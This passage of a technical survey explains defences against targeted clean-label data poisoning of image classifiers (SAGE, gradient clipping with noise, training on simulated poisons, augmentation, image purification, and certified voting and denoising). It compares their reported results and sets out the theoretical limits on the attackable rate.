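Unlike the other filters, Han and colleagues' SAGE requires a few images that an expert has confirmed as poisons. By default on CIFAR-10, it uses 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two verified poisons. These 22 images are far too few to train an ordinary poison detector, so SAGE compares every other image with them directly.

The comparison uses a feature extractor that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100. In each training step, they predicted the labels of some images from their similarity to others with known labels, which brought images of the same class closer together. To apply it as a filter, they compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between the features of a training image $i$ and those of each verified image $j$. The estimated probability that $i$ is a poison is

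$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. The number τ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes every image with an estimate of at least one half.

For example, suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images, and τ is 13 (Han and colleagues report values of about 13 and 3.5 in different tables). Each poison counts as much as 49 clean images, the estimate is 0.83, and SAGE removes the image. If the similarity to the poisons is 0.6 instead, the estimate is 0.27, and SAGE keeps the image.

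On CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons for feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, at pixel bounds from 8 to 22. The attacks' success rate after filtering was at most 5%. For gradient matching, SAGE removed fewer than 900 images in total, while EPIC removed more than 19,000. Training the extractor took about half an hour, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

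The success against gradient matching is surprising because its poisons can look like ordinary frogs in the victim's feature space. All 500 poisons come from the same computation for the same target, so they may share a pattern that a different feature extractor can detect. Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons. The attack succeeded in two of 20 trials, down from six without the defence, but this difference could be chance. Accuracy did not fall. Han and colleagues suggest that the attack needs a large enough share of its poisons to remain in order to succeed.

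Finding the first two poisons may be the hardest part. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who recognises every poison must check about 200 random images on average to find two, and about 2,000 if 0.1% are poisoned. Ordinary annotators, who miss most poisons of this kind, would need to check many more. The defence therefore requires checking far more than the 22 verified images.

SAGE seems better suited to cleaning up after a known attack than to preventing an unknown one. A victim who has noticed that the target is misclassified and traced some suspicious images could use them to find the other poisons. SAGE can't be used until someone has found a poison. The clean examples also need to cover all classes. When Han and colleagues picked them at random without balancing the classes, SAGE needed about five known poisons to find most of the others and removed at least 1,500 clean images.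 They didn't test SAGE with a poison among the supposedly clean examples.

Han and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about SAGE. Such an attacker wouldn't normally know which images the expert will verify, but could make the poisons less similar to each other, so that knowing two of them would help little in finding the rest. They acknowledge that this targets SAGE's main assumption but could also make each poison less effective.

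### How the filters compared in 2026

Han and colleagues tested several filters under the same conditions. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 16, with 500 poisons and 20 trials per attack. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked. Confusion Training adds mislabelled clean images so that the network has difficulty learning normal patterns but still fits the poisons, which makes the poisons easier to detect.

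| Filter | Bullseye Polytope, success | Gradient matching, success | Accuracy with gradient matching | Images removed | Poisons among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 94.9% | – | – |
| SAGE | 0% | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |
| EPIC | 15% | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Meta-Sift | 35% | 40% | 89.5% | 1,000 | 51 |
| Confusion Training | 70% | 15% | 90.5% | not reported | not reported |

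(The last two columns are for gradient matching.)

The success rates for gradient matching are not reliable evidence of how well the defences work. Deep k-NN removed only 225 images, less than half a percent of the total, and left 461 poisons in place, yet the success rate fell from 95% to 10% and accuracy fell by almost five percentage points. Removing so few images shouldn't have lowered accuracy that much. In Yang and colleagues' test, the same filter lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and barely affected the attack. The victim models with a filter may therefore have been trained differently from those without one, in a way that also weakened the attack. The length of training alone can have a large effect. Without a defence, the success rate in Yang and colleagues' test was 25% after 40 epochs and 45% after 200.

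The number of poisons found is more informative. SAGE left only about 20 of 500 in the training set, so it would probably have stopped most attacks regardless of how the victim trained. Deep k-NN's low success rate is much weaker evidence about the filter. Deep k-NN also finds more poisons when the attacker makes larger changes. For Bullseye Polytope, it found 65 at ε = 8, 176 at ε = 16 and 219 at ε = 22. This fits the near-perfect results of 2019, when attackers changed the images even more.

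Small differences between the success rates mean little with only 20 trials, especially because targets vary so much in difficulty, as Xu and colleagues found. A defence that works on randomly chosen targets may still fail to protect the ones that are easiest to attack.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A victim can also keep all the images and limit how much any one of them can affect the weights. *Differentially private* training does this by changing the usual training step to

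$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B} g_i\,\min\{1,\,C/\|g_i\|\}+\text{noise}\Big),$$

where $g_i$ is now the gradient of image $i$ with respect to all the weights. If a gradient is longer than $C$, the victim shortens it to that length. With $C=1$, a gradient of length 5 counts only a fifth as much as before. Random noise then hides part of the remaining influence. The method was developed to protect the privacy of people in the training data, and with enough noise it can also provide a mathematical guarantee against poisoning.

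In their 2020 test on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues kept the clipping fixed and increased the noise. Bringing the success rate of gradient matching below 15% reduced accuracy by over 20 percentage points. To save computation, they clipped the gradient of each whole batch rather than of each image, so a single poisoned image could contribute more to a training step than full differential privacy would allow.

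Geiping and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the noise level. The attacker clipped the poisons' gradients and added fresh noise to them at every step of the computation, as the victim would during training. They report that even this simple change works well as a counter-attack.

Later tests also found that clipping and noise greatly reduced accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' 200-epoch test at ε = 8, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 2%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 81%. Geiping and colleagues found in 2021 that Bullseye Polytope, on a fixed extractor, still succeeded 85% of the time at a noise level that lowered accuracy by 22 points. The attack may still work because 500 poisons all push the last layer in a similar direction, while random noise partly cancels out over many steps.

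### Training on simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues' 2021 defence prepares the network for poisoning by attacking it throughout training. The victim randomly divides each batch into pretend poisons and pretend targets. If the share $s$ of pretend poisons is three quarters, a batch of 128 has about 96 pretend poisons and 32 pretend targets. The victim gives the targets a wrong label, usually the most common label among the pretend poisons, and alters the poisons with five steps of gradient matching. The victim then trains the network on the whole batch with the correct labels.

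The network thus learns to classify images correctly even when other images in the same batch push it towards an error. The victim can simulate the attack in a few steps because it has access to the network's current weights, whereas the real attacker computes poisons on a surrogate in 250 steps. The victim doesn't need to know the real target or have any verified clean images, but must choose how far the simulated attack may change each pixel.

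The defence also changes how the network treats real poisons. When a frog picture has airplane features, an ordinary network learns to classify it as a frog and misclassifies the target as a result. Geiping and colleagues found that a defended network tended to classify such a poison as an airplane despite its label. The attacks on fixed extractors rely on the victim fitting the poisons, so this removes what would otherwise cause the target to be misclassified.

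With $s$ = 0.75, the success rate fell from 90% to 0% for gradient matching, from 69.5% to 10% for MetaPoison, and from 100% to 15% for feature collision. The attackers knew about the defence where the test allowed it. They trained their surrogates with the same defence and settings before computing the poisons, and for pre-trained victims they had the exact defended weights. Geiping and colleagues also tried simulating poisons while computing the real ones, but this weakened the attack.

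This evidence is stronger than that for EPIC or SAGE, although the defence's designers also designed the attacks on it. Each result comes from only 20 trials, so even when no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. Attacks succeeded more often when a larger share of the poison class was altered, but the defence still helped when every image in the class was a poison.

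The table compares this defence with others in two settings. The gradient-matching results are from Yang and colleagues, who trained from scratch for 40 epochs at ε = 8. The Bullseye Polytope results are from Geiping and colleagues (2021), who used a fixed feature extractor at ε = 16. Both tests used a 1% poisoning budget on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Gradient matching, success | Accuracy | Bullseye Polytope, success | Accuracy |
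|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | 75% | 91.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 0% | 92.1% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Clipping and noise | 2% | 70.3% | 85% | 69.8% |
| Simulated poisons, $s$ = 0.5 | 1% | 90.7% | 70% | 89.8% |
| Simulated poisons, $s$ = 0.75 | 0% | 88.0% | 10% | 88.6% |

With a fixed feature extractor, the two simple filters did better than training with simulated poisons and took less time. The victim trains only the last layer in this setting, so changing the training can affect less of the model. When the victim trained the whole model from scratch, simulated poisons gave much better protection relative to the accuracy lost, but training took over two hours instead of 15 minutes. EPIC achieved similar results in about 20 minutes but was not tested against an informed attacker.

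The extractor itself can provide much of the protection. When Geiping and colleagues trained it with simulated poisons and then fitted the last layer in the ordinary way on poisoned data, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in only 20% of trials. Someone who publishes an extractor could therefore protect users who take no precautions, though accuracy would fall by about three points.

A more general form of *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to classify altered images correctly, also helps. Although designed to counter evasion, it reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate to 5% in the 2021 test, but accuracy fell to 77.8%, over ten points lower than with simulated poisons.

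### Strong augmentation

In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues proposed strong data augmentation, such as *mixup* and *cutout*, as a defence and said it did not reduce accuracy. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, usually with their labels blended in the same proportion. Cutout covers part of each image with a grey patch.

In 2021, Geiping and colleagues explained mixup and cutout as simple versions of training on simulated poisons. The 2018 attack on fully retrained networks overlaid a faint copy of the target on each frog image, and mixup produces similar blends at random. Mixup typically labels a blend of 70% frog and 30% airplane in those proportions, so the network learns to treat traces of an airplane as evidence for "airplane", whereas the attacker needs it to associate them with "frog". Cutout similarly imitates an attack that pastes a patch onto images.

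This explanation applies less directly to gradient matching, where the alterations do not have to resemble the target. Simple random changes to the images can also be too weak a defence. In the 2021 test with a fixed extractor, adding random noise reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate only from 100% to 90%.

Ordinary shifts and flips weakened gradient matching considerably until the attacker included them in the computation. Testing augmentation only against unprepared attackers can therefore overstate how well it protects. Mixup is also simple arithmetic on pixel values, so an attacker could try to prepare for it in the same way.

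### Redrawing the images

A victim can also try to remove the alterations while keeping the images. JPEG compression is a crude way to do this. It stopped nearly all of Chen and colleagues' attacks but lowered accuracy somewhat. Generative models can redraw images, which then look more natural than heavily compressed ones.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) uses a network that represents each part of an image by the closest match in a limited set of learned patterns, called a *codebook*, and then reconstructs the image from those patterns. A small change to the pixels often doesn't alter which pattern is closest, so the change disappears in the reconstruction. The network is also trained to produce natural-looking images, which helps preserve the details that a classifier needs. The paper reports attack success rates of 0% to 1.64% and classifier accuracies of 91% to 95%. The method processes each image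 in one pass and is 50 times faster than cleaning with a diffusion model, which takes many steps.

These summary figures don't distinguish between attackers who had prepared for the cleaning and those who had not. An attacker with a copy of the cleaning network could look for alterations that change which patterns the network selects, and so gain some influence over the reconstructed image. The limited codebook makes this harder, because an alteration has no effect unless it is large enough to make the network select a different pattern.

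*ECLIPSE* (2024) cleans images with a diffusion model trained on a small number of clean ones. It did test this defence against an attack designed to defeat it, and reports that the defence held up. However, it addresses poisons that lower a model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisons need to change only one prediction, so cleaning that restores overall accuracy could still leave enough of the alterations for a targeted attack to succeed.

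## Mathematical guarantees against a targeted poisoner

Unlike the defences described so far, a mathematical guarantee covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. Some guarantees apply to a whole family of classifiers and limit the share of possible targets whose classification an attacker could change. Others, called *certificates*, apply to one trained system and one test image.

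### How an attacker chooses where the errors fall

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues study an idealised two-class learner in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021). The learner picks a rule from a fixed set, which includes one that labels every possible input correctly. The learner is *consistent* if the rule it picks fits every training example. The attacker knows the correct rule, the clean training set and the target, and may add any number of correctly labelled examples.

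This attacker can't raise a consistent learner's overall error by much. The rule the learner picks after the attack must still fit all the clean examples, and if there are enough of them, drawn at random, every rule that fits them has a low error. The poisons only influence which of these rules the learner picks. With $m$ clean examples, the error stays below roughly $d/m$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the set of rules is by the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. For flat boundaries in a space with $n$ features, $d$ is $n+1$.

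But a low overall error doesn't protect any particular input. Blum and colleagues therefore define the *attackable rate*, the probability that a random test input $x$ can be attacked:

$$\Pr_x\big[\text{some correctly labelled additions } P \text{ give } A(S\cup P)(x)\neq h^*(x)\big].$$

Here $S$ is the clean training set, $A(S\cup P)$ is the rule the learner picks after the attacker adds $P$, and $h^*$ is the correct rule. The attacker may choose a different $P$ for each input. The attacker may also add nothing, so the attackable rate is never below the ordinary error.

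In the main example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule marks one interval, which may be empty, as positive and everything else as negative. Suppose the correct rule marks nothing as positive, and the training examples are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all negative.

One learner always picks the shortest interval that fits the training data. Here it picks the empty interval, which is correct. Every correctly labelled poison is therefore negative, so no poison can change the learner's choice, and the attackable rate is zero.

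Another learner picks the longest interval that fits, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so it classifies 0.3 correctly. The attacker now adds 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with their correct negative labels. The longest gap is then between 0.2 and 0.5, and the learner marks 0.3 as positive. The attacker can do this for any input that isn't in the training set by filling the other gaps until the target's gap is the longest, so the attackable rate is 100%.

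If all inputs are equally likely, this attack lowers the learner's overall error from 40% to 30%. With 999 random training examples, the longest gap covers about 0.75% of the range on average. The victim would measure over 99% accuracy, but the attacker could still cause an error on almost any input.

When the correct interval isn't empty, correctly labelled additions can only extend the shortest-interval learner's interval towards the correct one, so they can remove errors but never create them. The learner's attackable rate therefore equals its ordinary error, which is about $1/m$, again without the logarithmic factor.

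Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study an attacker who sees the clean examples but not the test input. They confirm that every consistent learner keeps a low overall error, however many correctly labelled examples the attacker adds. But one algorithm that is close to optimal on clean data can be forced to an error of 25%, even with a VC dimension of 1, if the attacker doubles the size of the training set. The algorithm relies on the examples being interchangeable random draws, and the added examples break that assumption.

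### Linear classifiers

Of these models, a linear classifier is the closest to fixed-extractor training. Blum and colleagues prove that when there are two or more features and the data may lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate for linear classifiers.

The proof uses points on a sphere. A flat boundary cuts the sphere in a circle, and all the clean examples lie on that circle with a positive label. The attacker adds negative examples from a second circle of the same size, which touches the first only at the target. All labels are correct, but a different linear rule, under which the second circle is the boundary and the target is negative, fits the data equally well. The data don't determine which circle is the real boundary, so the learner misclassifies the target half the time.

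If all clean data keep some distance from the boundary, a low attackable rate becomes possible, but the number of examples required can grow exponentially with the number of features. Write ρ for the attackable rate that the victim will tolerate (the paper uses ε). For a distance of 1/16, in a space where all inputs lie within about 1 of the origin, and for more than 256 features, there are data for which every learner needs more than

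$$\frac{e^{(n-1)/128}}{192\,\rho}$$

clean examples. At ρ = 1%, this is 28 examples for the 512 features of a ResNet-18, 4.6 million for the 2,048 features of InceptionV3, and about 14 billion for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. For the smallest of these spaces, then, the bound is no obstacle.

Blum and colleagues consider the support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the examples of both classes. With 2,048 features, it can need over a million examples to keep the attackable rate at 1%, even if the attacker adds only one poison. In a space with so many dimensions, a random target is usually far from every training example of its own class, so the attacker can place a poison of the other class closer to it. This resembles the feature collisions in the dog-and-fish experiment, but the bound applies to artificial data and doesn't explain that result.

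### When the number of poisons is limited

Better guarantees are possible if the attacker can add at most $t$ poisons. Blum and colleagues split the training set at random into $10t+1$ blocks, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. At most $t$ blocks contain a poison. If the vote is wrong, at least $5t+1$ classifiers are wrong, so at least $4t+1$ of them learned only from clean data. An attack therefore succeeds only on inputs that many clean classifiers already get wrong, and such inputs are rare if each block is large enough.

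The method needs about $dt/\rho$ clean examples to withstand $t$ poisons at an attackable rate of $\rho$, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For some sets of rules, no method can do much better. With 512 features, $d$ is 513, so withstanding 500 poisons at an attackable rate of 1% would take around 26 million examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000, for which the formula gives an attackable rate of about 1% with a single poison. With 98 or more poisons, the rate exceeds 100% and the guarantee no longer limits the attack.

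In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) consider a stronger attacker, who may replace a share $\eta$ of the training examples with anything, including wrongly labelled ones. They cite a 2021 result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that the error under attack can fall to zero only if $\eta$ does too. They show that when a correct rule exists, the lowest achievable error is proportional to $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of rules being learned.

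Since η is the number of poisons divided by the number of examples, this is the same quantity as $dt/m$ in Blum and colleagues' work. So in the worst case, forcing the attacker to use correct labels gives the victim little extra protection. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same, because 1% of 50,000 images and 1% of 50 million give the same bound.

The attacker can do more damage if no rule in the set is perfect. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show that the attacker can raise the error rate by about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, and that a suitable randomised learner can limit the increase to about that much. With $d=1$ and $\eta=1\%$, this is about 10 percentage points, whereas $d\eta$ is 1%.

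A biased coin illustrates the attack. The learner sees many tosses and guesses the next one. The attacker knows the next toss and may change 1% of those the learner sees, enough to shift the apparent share of heads by one percentage point in either direction. As the coin's true share of heads rises from 40% to 60%, a good learner must go from mostly guessing tails to mostly guessing heads. That rise spans ten two-point ranges, so the learner's chance of guessing heads must change by roughly a tenth across at least one of them. If the coin's true share is in the middle of that range, the attacker shifts the apparent share towards whichever end makes the learner more likely to be wrong.

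None of these formulas can predict a success rate for deep networks. A network the size of a ResNet-18 can fit 50,000 images even when their labels are random, so its VC dimension is presumably at least 50,000. The bound then reaches 100% with a single poison. The theory also assumes that some available rule is correct on every input, and the guarantee is weaker without that assumption. It allows poisons that resemble nothing in the real data, while an attacker with a pixel bound must stay close to a real photograph. The lower bounds come from data constructed to be difficult, and photographs may be easier to defend.

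### Voting among models trained on separate images

A certificate avoids most of these assumptions because it depends on how a particular system classifies a particular image. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by dividing the training set into $k$ parts, training one model on each part and classifying every test image by a vote among the models.

The defence assigns each image to a part by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by $k$. The assignment depends only on that image, so altering one image never moves another to a different part. The defence also fixes the random seeds and the order of the images, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

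For example, suppose 250 models vote on the target, 150 for "airplane", 60 for "frog" and 40 for other classes. The most damaging thing a poisoned model can do is switch its vote from "airplane" to "frog", which narrows the gap by two. After 45 switches, both classes have 105 votes. Levine and Feizi give a tie to the class that comes first in a fixed list. In general, the prediction is safe against

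$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-b}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changed models, where $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winner and $n_2$ the number for its closest rival. The value of $b$ is 0 if the winner would also win a tie, and 1 otherwise. Here this gives 45 or 44 models.

An added image affects only one model, but an altered image can affect two, because a change in its pixel sum can move it from one part to another. Altering any 22 images therefore changes at most 44 models, which is too few to change the prediction. The guarantee depends only on the number of images altered, so it holds however large the alterations are, even if the attacker also changes the labels.

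A 1% poisoning budget on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker alter 500 training images. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models would guarantee a prediction against only 62 altered images. To guarantee it against 500, the victim would need at least 2,000 models, each trained on about 25 images and all in agreement.

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. For at least half of the test images, the vote was correct and certified against the number of changes in the fourth column. Adding or removing an image counts as one change.

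| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without poisoning | Certified changes | Equivalent in altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 10 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 224 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 254 |

More models allow a larger gap between the votes, but each model learns from fewer images. On CIFAR-10, a single model was right 56% of the time when trained on about 1,000 images and 23% of the time when trained on about 50. Digits are much easier to classify, and models trained on only 20 images each got half of them right.

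An attack can fail even without a certificate against it, because the calculation assumes that every poison changes the models trained on it in the worst possible way. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, tested run-off election, a later voting method, with 250 models on CIFAR-10. Gradient matching with 500 poisons at ε = 16 succeeded in 10% of trials, compared with 65% against an undefended network. The defence also lowered accuracy from 92% to 70%.

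Better certificates will probably require models that need fewer training images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat stronger certificates from the same data by using each image to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the best learner needs at least $n$ examples for a reliable prediction, a training set of $N$ examples can withstand only on the order of $N/n$ poisons. If this is correct, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor.

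Levine and Feizi's results for label flipping show how much data efficiency matters. A label-flipping attacker can't alter the images, so all the models can share a feature extractor trained on the whole dataset without labels. With 1,000 models sharing an extractor on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate, and for half of the test images it was certified against 392 changed labels.

This certificate doesn't cover clean-label poisoning, because altered images could corrupt the shared extractor. A victim could avoid that problem by taking the extractor from a source the attacker can't reach. If the votes were equally clear, the certificate would then cover roughly 200 altered images, much closer to the number an attacker could realistically alter. Fixed-extractor training, where known attacks work best, may therefore also be the easiest setting to certify. However, an extractor trained on other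 data could be less accurate.

### Limits on the total change to the pixels

Hong and colleagues' method certifies predictions against limited changes to the pixels of the training images. The victim adds random noise to every training image, removes it with a diffusion model and trains a classifier on the result. The victim repeats this many times with new noise, and the classifiers vote on each test image. If nearly all of them agree despite large random changes to the training data, a much smaller deliberate change can't overturn the majority.

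Let σ be the strength of the noise, and let $p$ be the share of classifiers that would choose the winning class if the victim could train infinitely many. The prediction is safe as long as

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|^2}\;<\;\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change to training image $i$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The sum runs over the whole training set, so the attacker can spend the allowance on one image or spread it over many. The victim can only estimate $p$ from a limited number of classifiers, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty. It also requires a diffusion model that the attacker hasn't influenced.

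The guarantee covers only tiny changes. If 1,000 classifiers all agree and σ is 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, then with 99.9% confidence $p$ is at least 99.3%. The right-hand side is then about 0.62, or 157 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who uses all of this on one CIFAR-10 image could change each of its 3,072 values by 2.8. If the attacker spreads it evenly over 500 poisons, each value can change by 0.13, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

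According to Levine and Feizi, such certificates are small because guarantees based on adding noise are known to weaken as the number of pixels grows. Their own guarantee covers only four altered images, but it holds even if the attacker replaces those images completely.

To calculate certificates, Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each taking 15 seconds. Without poisoning, accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with the most. In practice, training on denoised images stopped attacks that far exceeded the certified limits. The table gives their results for 500 poisons at ε = 16, averaged over 100 trials.

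| Noise σ | Bullseye Polytope, success | Accuracy | Gradient matching, success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 100% | 93.5% | 65% | 92.3% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 93.3% | 9% | 86.5% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 92.7% | 3% | 71.9% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 90.8% | 9% | 46.0% |

Light denoising barely reduced accuracy when the attacker knew the pre-trained extractor, as in the Bullseye Polytope tests. It reduced accuracy much more when networks were trained from scratch, as in the gradient-matching tests. At σ = 0.5, the classifier makes so many mistakes that ordinary errors could explain a 9% success rate.

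How well denoising works also depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Hong and colleagues ran gradient matching with a limit on the total change to each image instead of on the change to each value. Denoising at σ = 0.1 then reduced the success rate only from 71% to 54%. Reducing it to 10% required σ = 0.25, which lowered accuracy by 20 points.

Hong and colleagues call the gap between their certificates and the measured results extremely large. They suggest that current attacks may use only a fraction of the changes an attacker could make, or that the certificates may greatly understate the real protection. They ran existing attacks that were not designed to survive denoising, so the low success rates don't show which explanation is right. A certificate from differentially private training doesn't close the gap either. They report that on CIFAR-10 it is valid only if the attacker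 alters a single training example.

### Certifying ordinary training

Voting and denoising change how the victim trains, whereas newer methods are meant to certify an ordinary training run. The exact calculation by Sosnin and colleagues for small linear models is *sound and complete*. If the solver proves that no attack can succeed within the stated bounds, the prediction is safe, and if such an attack exists, the solver can find it. A partition certificate is sound but not complete, because a prediction without one may still be safe.

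*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who changes training labels. Even for linear classifiers, finding the smallest number of label changes that lets a classifier fit the data and misclassify the target is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper therefore computes lower and upper bounds on this number. In one example, changing two labels among thousands is enough to have a handwritten 0 classified as a 4. These bounds don't apply to clean-label poisoning.

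*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses approximation to cover more kinds of attack. It calculates ranges that must contain the trained weights whatever the attacker does within the assumed limits, then checks whether any weights in those ranges could change the prediction. Earlier methods of this type covered only small changes, though these could be made to every training example. This method also covers an attacker who changes a few examples by any amount, as partition voting does. The ranges can include weights that no real attack would produce, so a failed check doesn't prove that the target is vulnerable.
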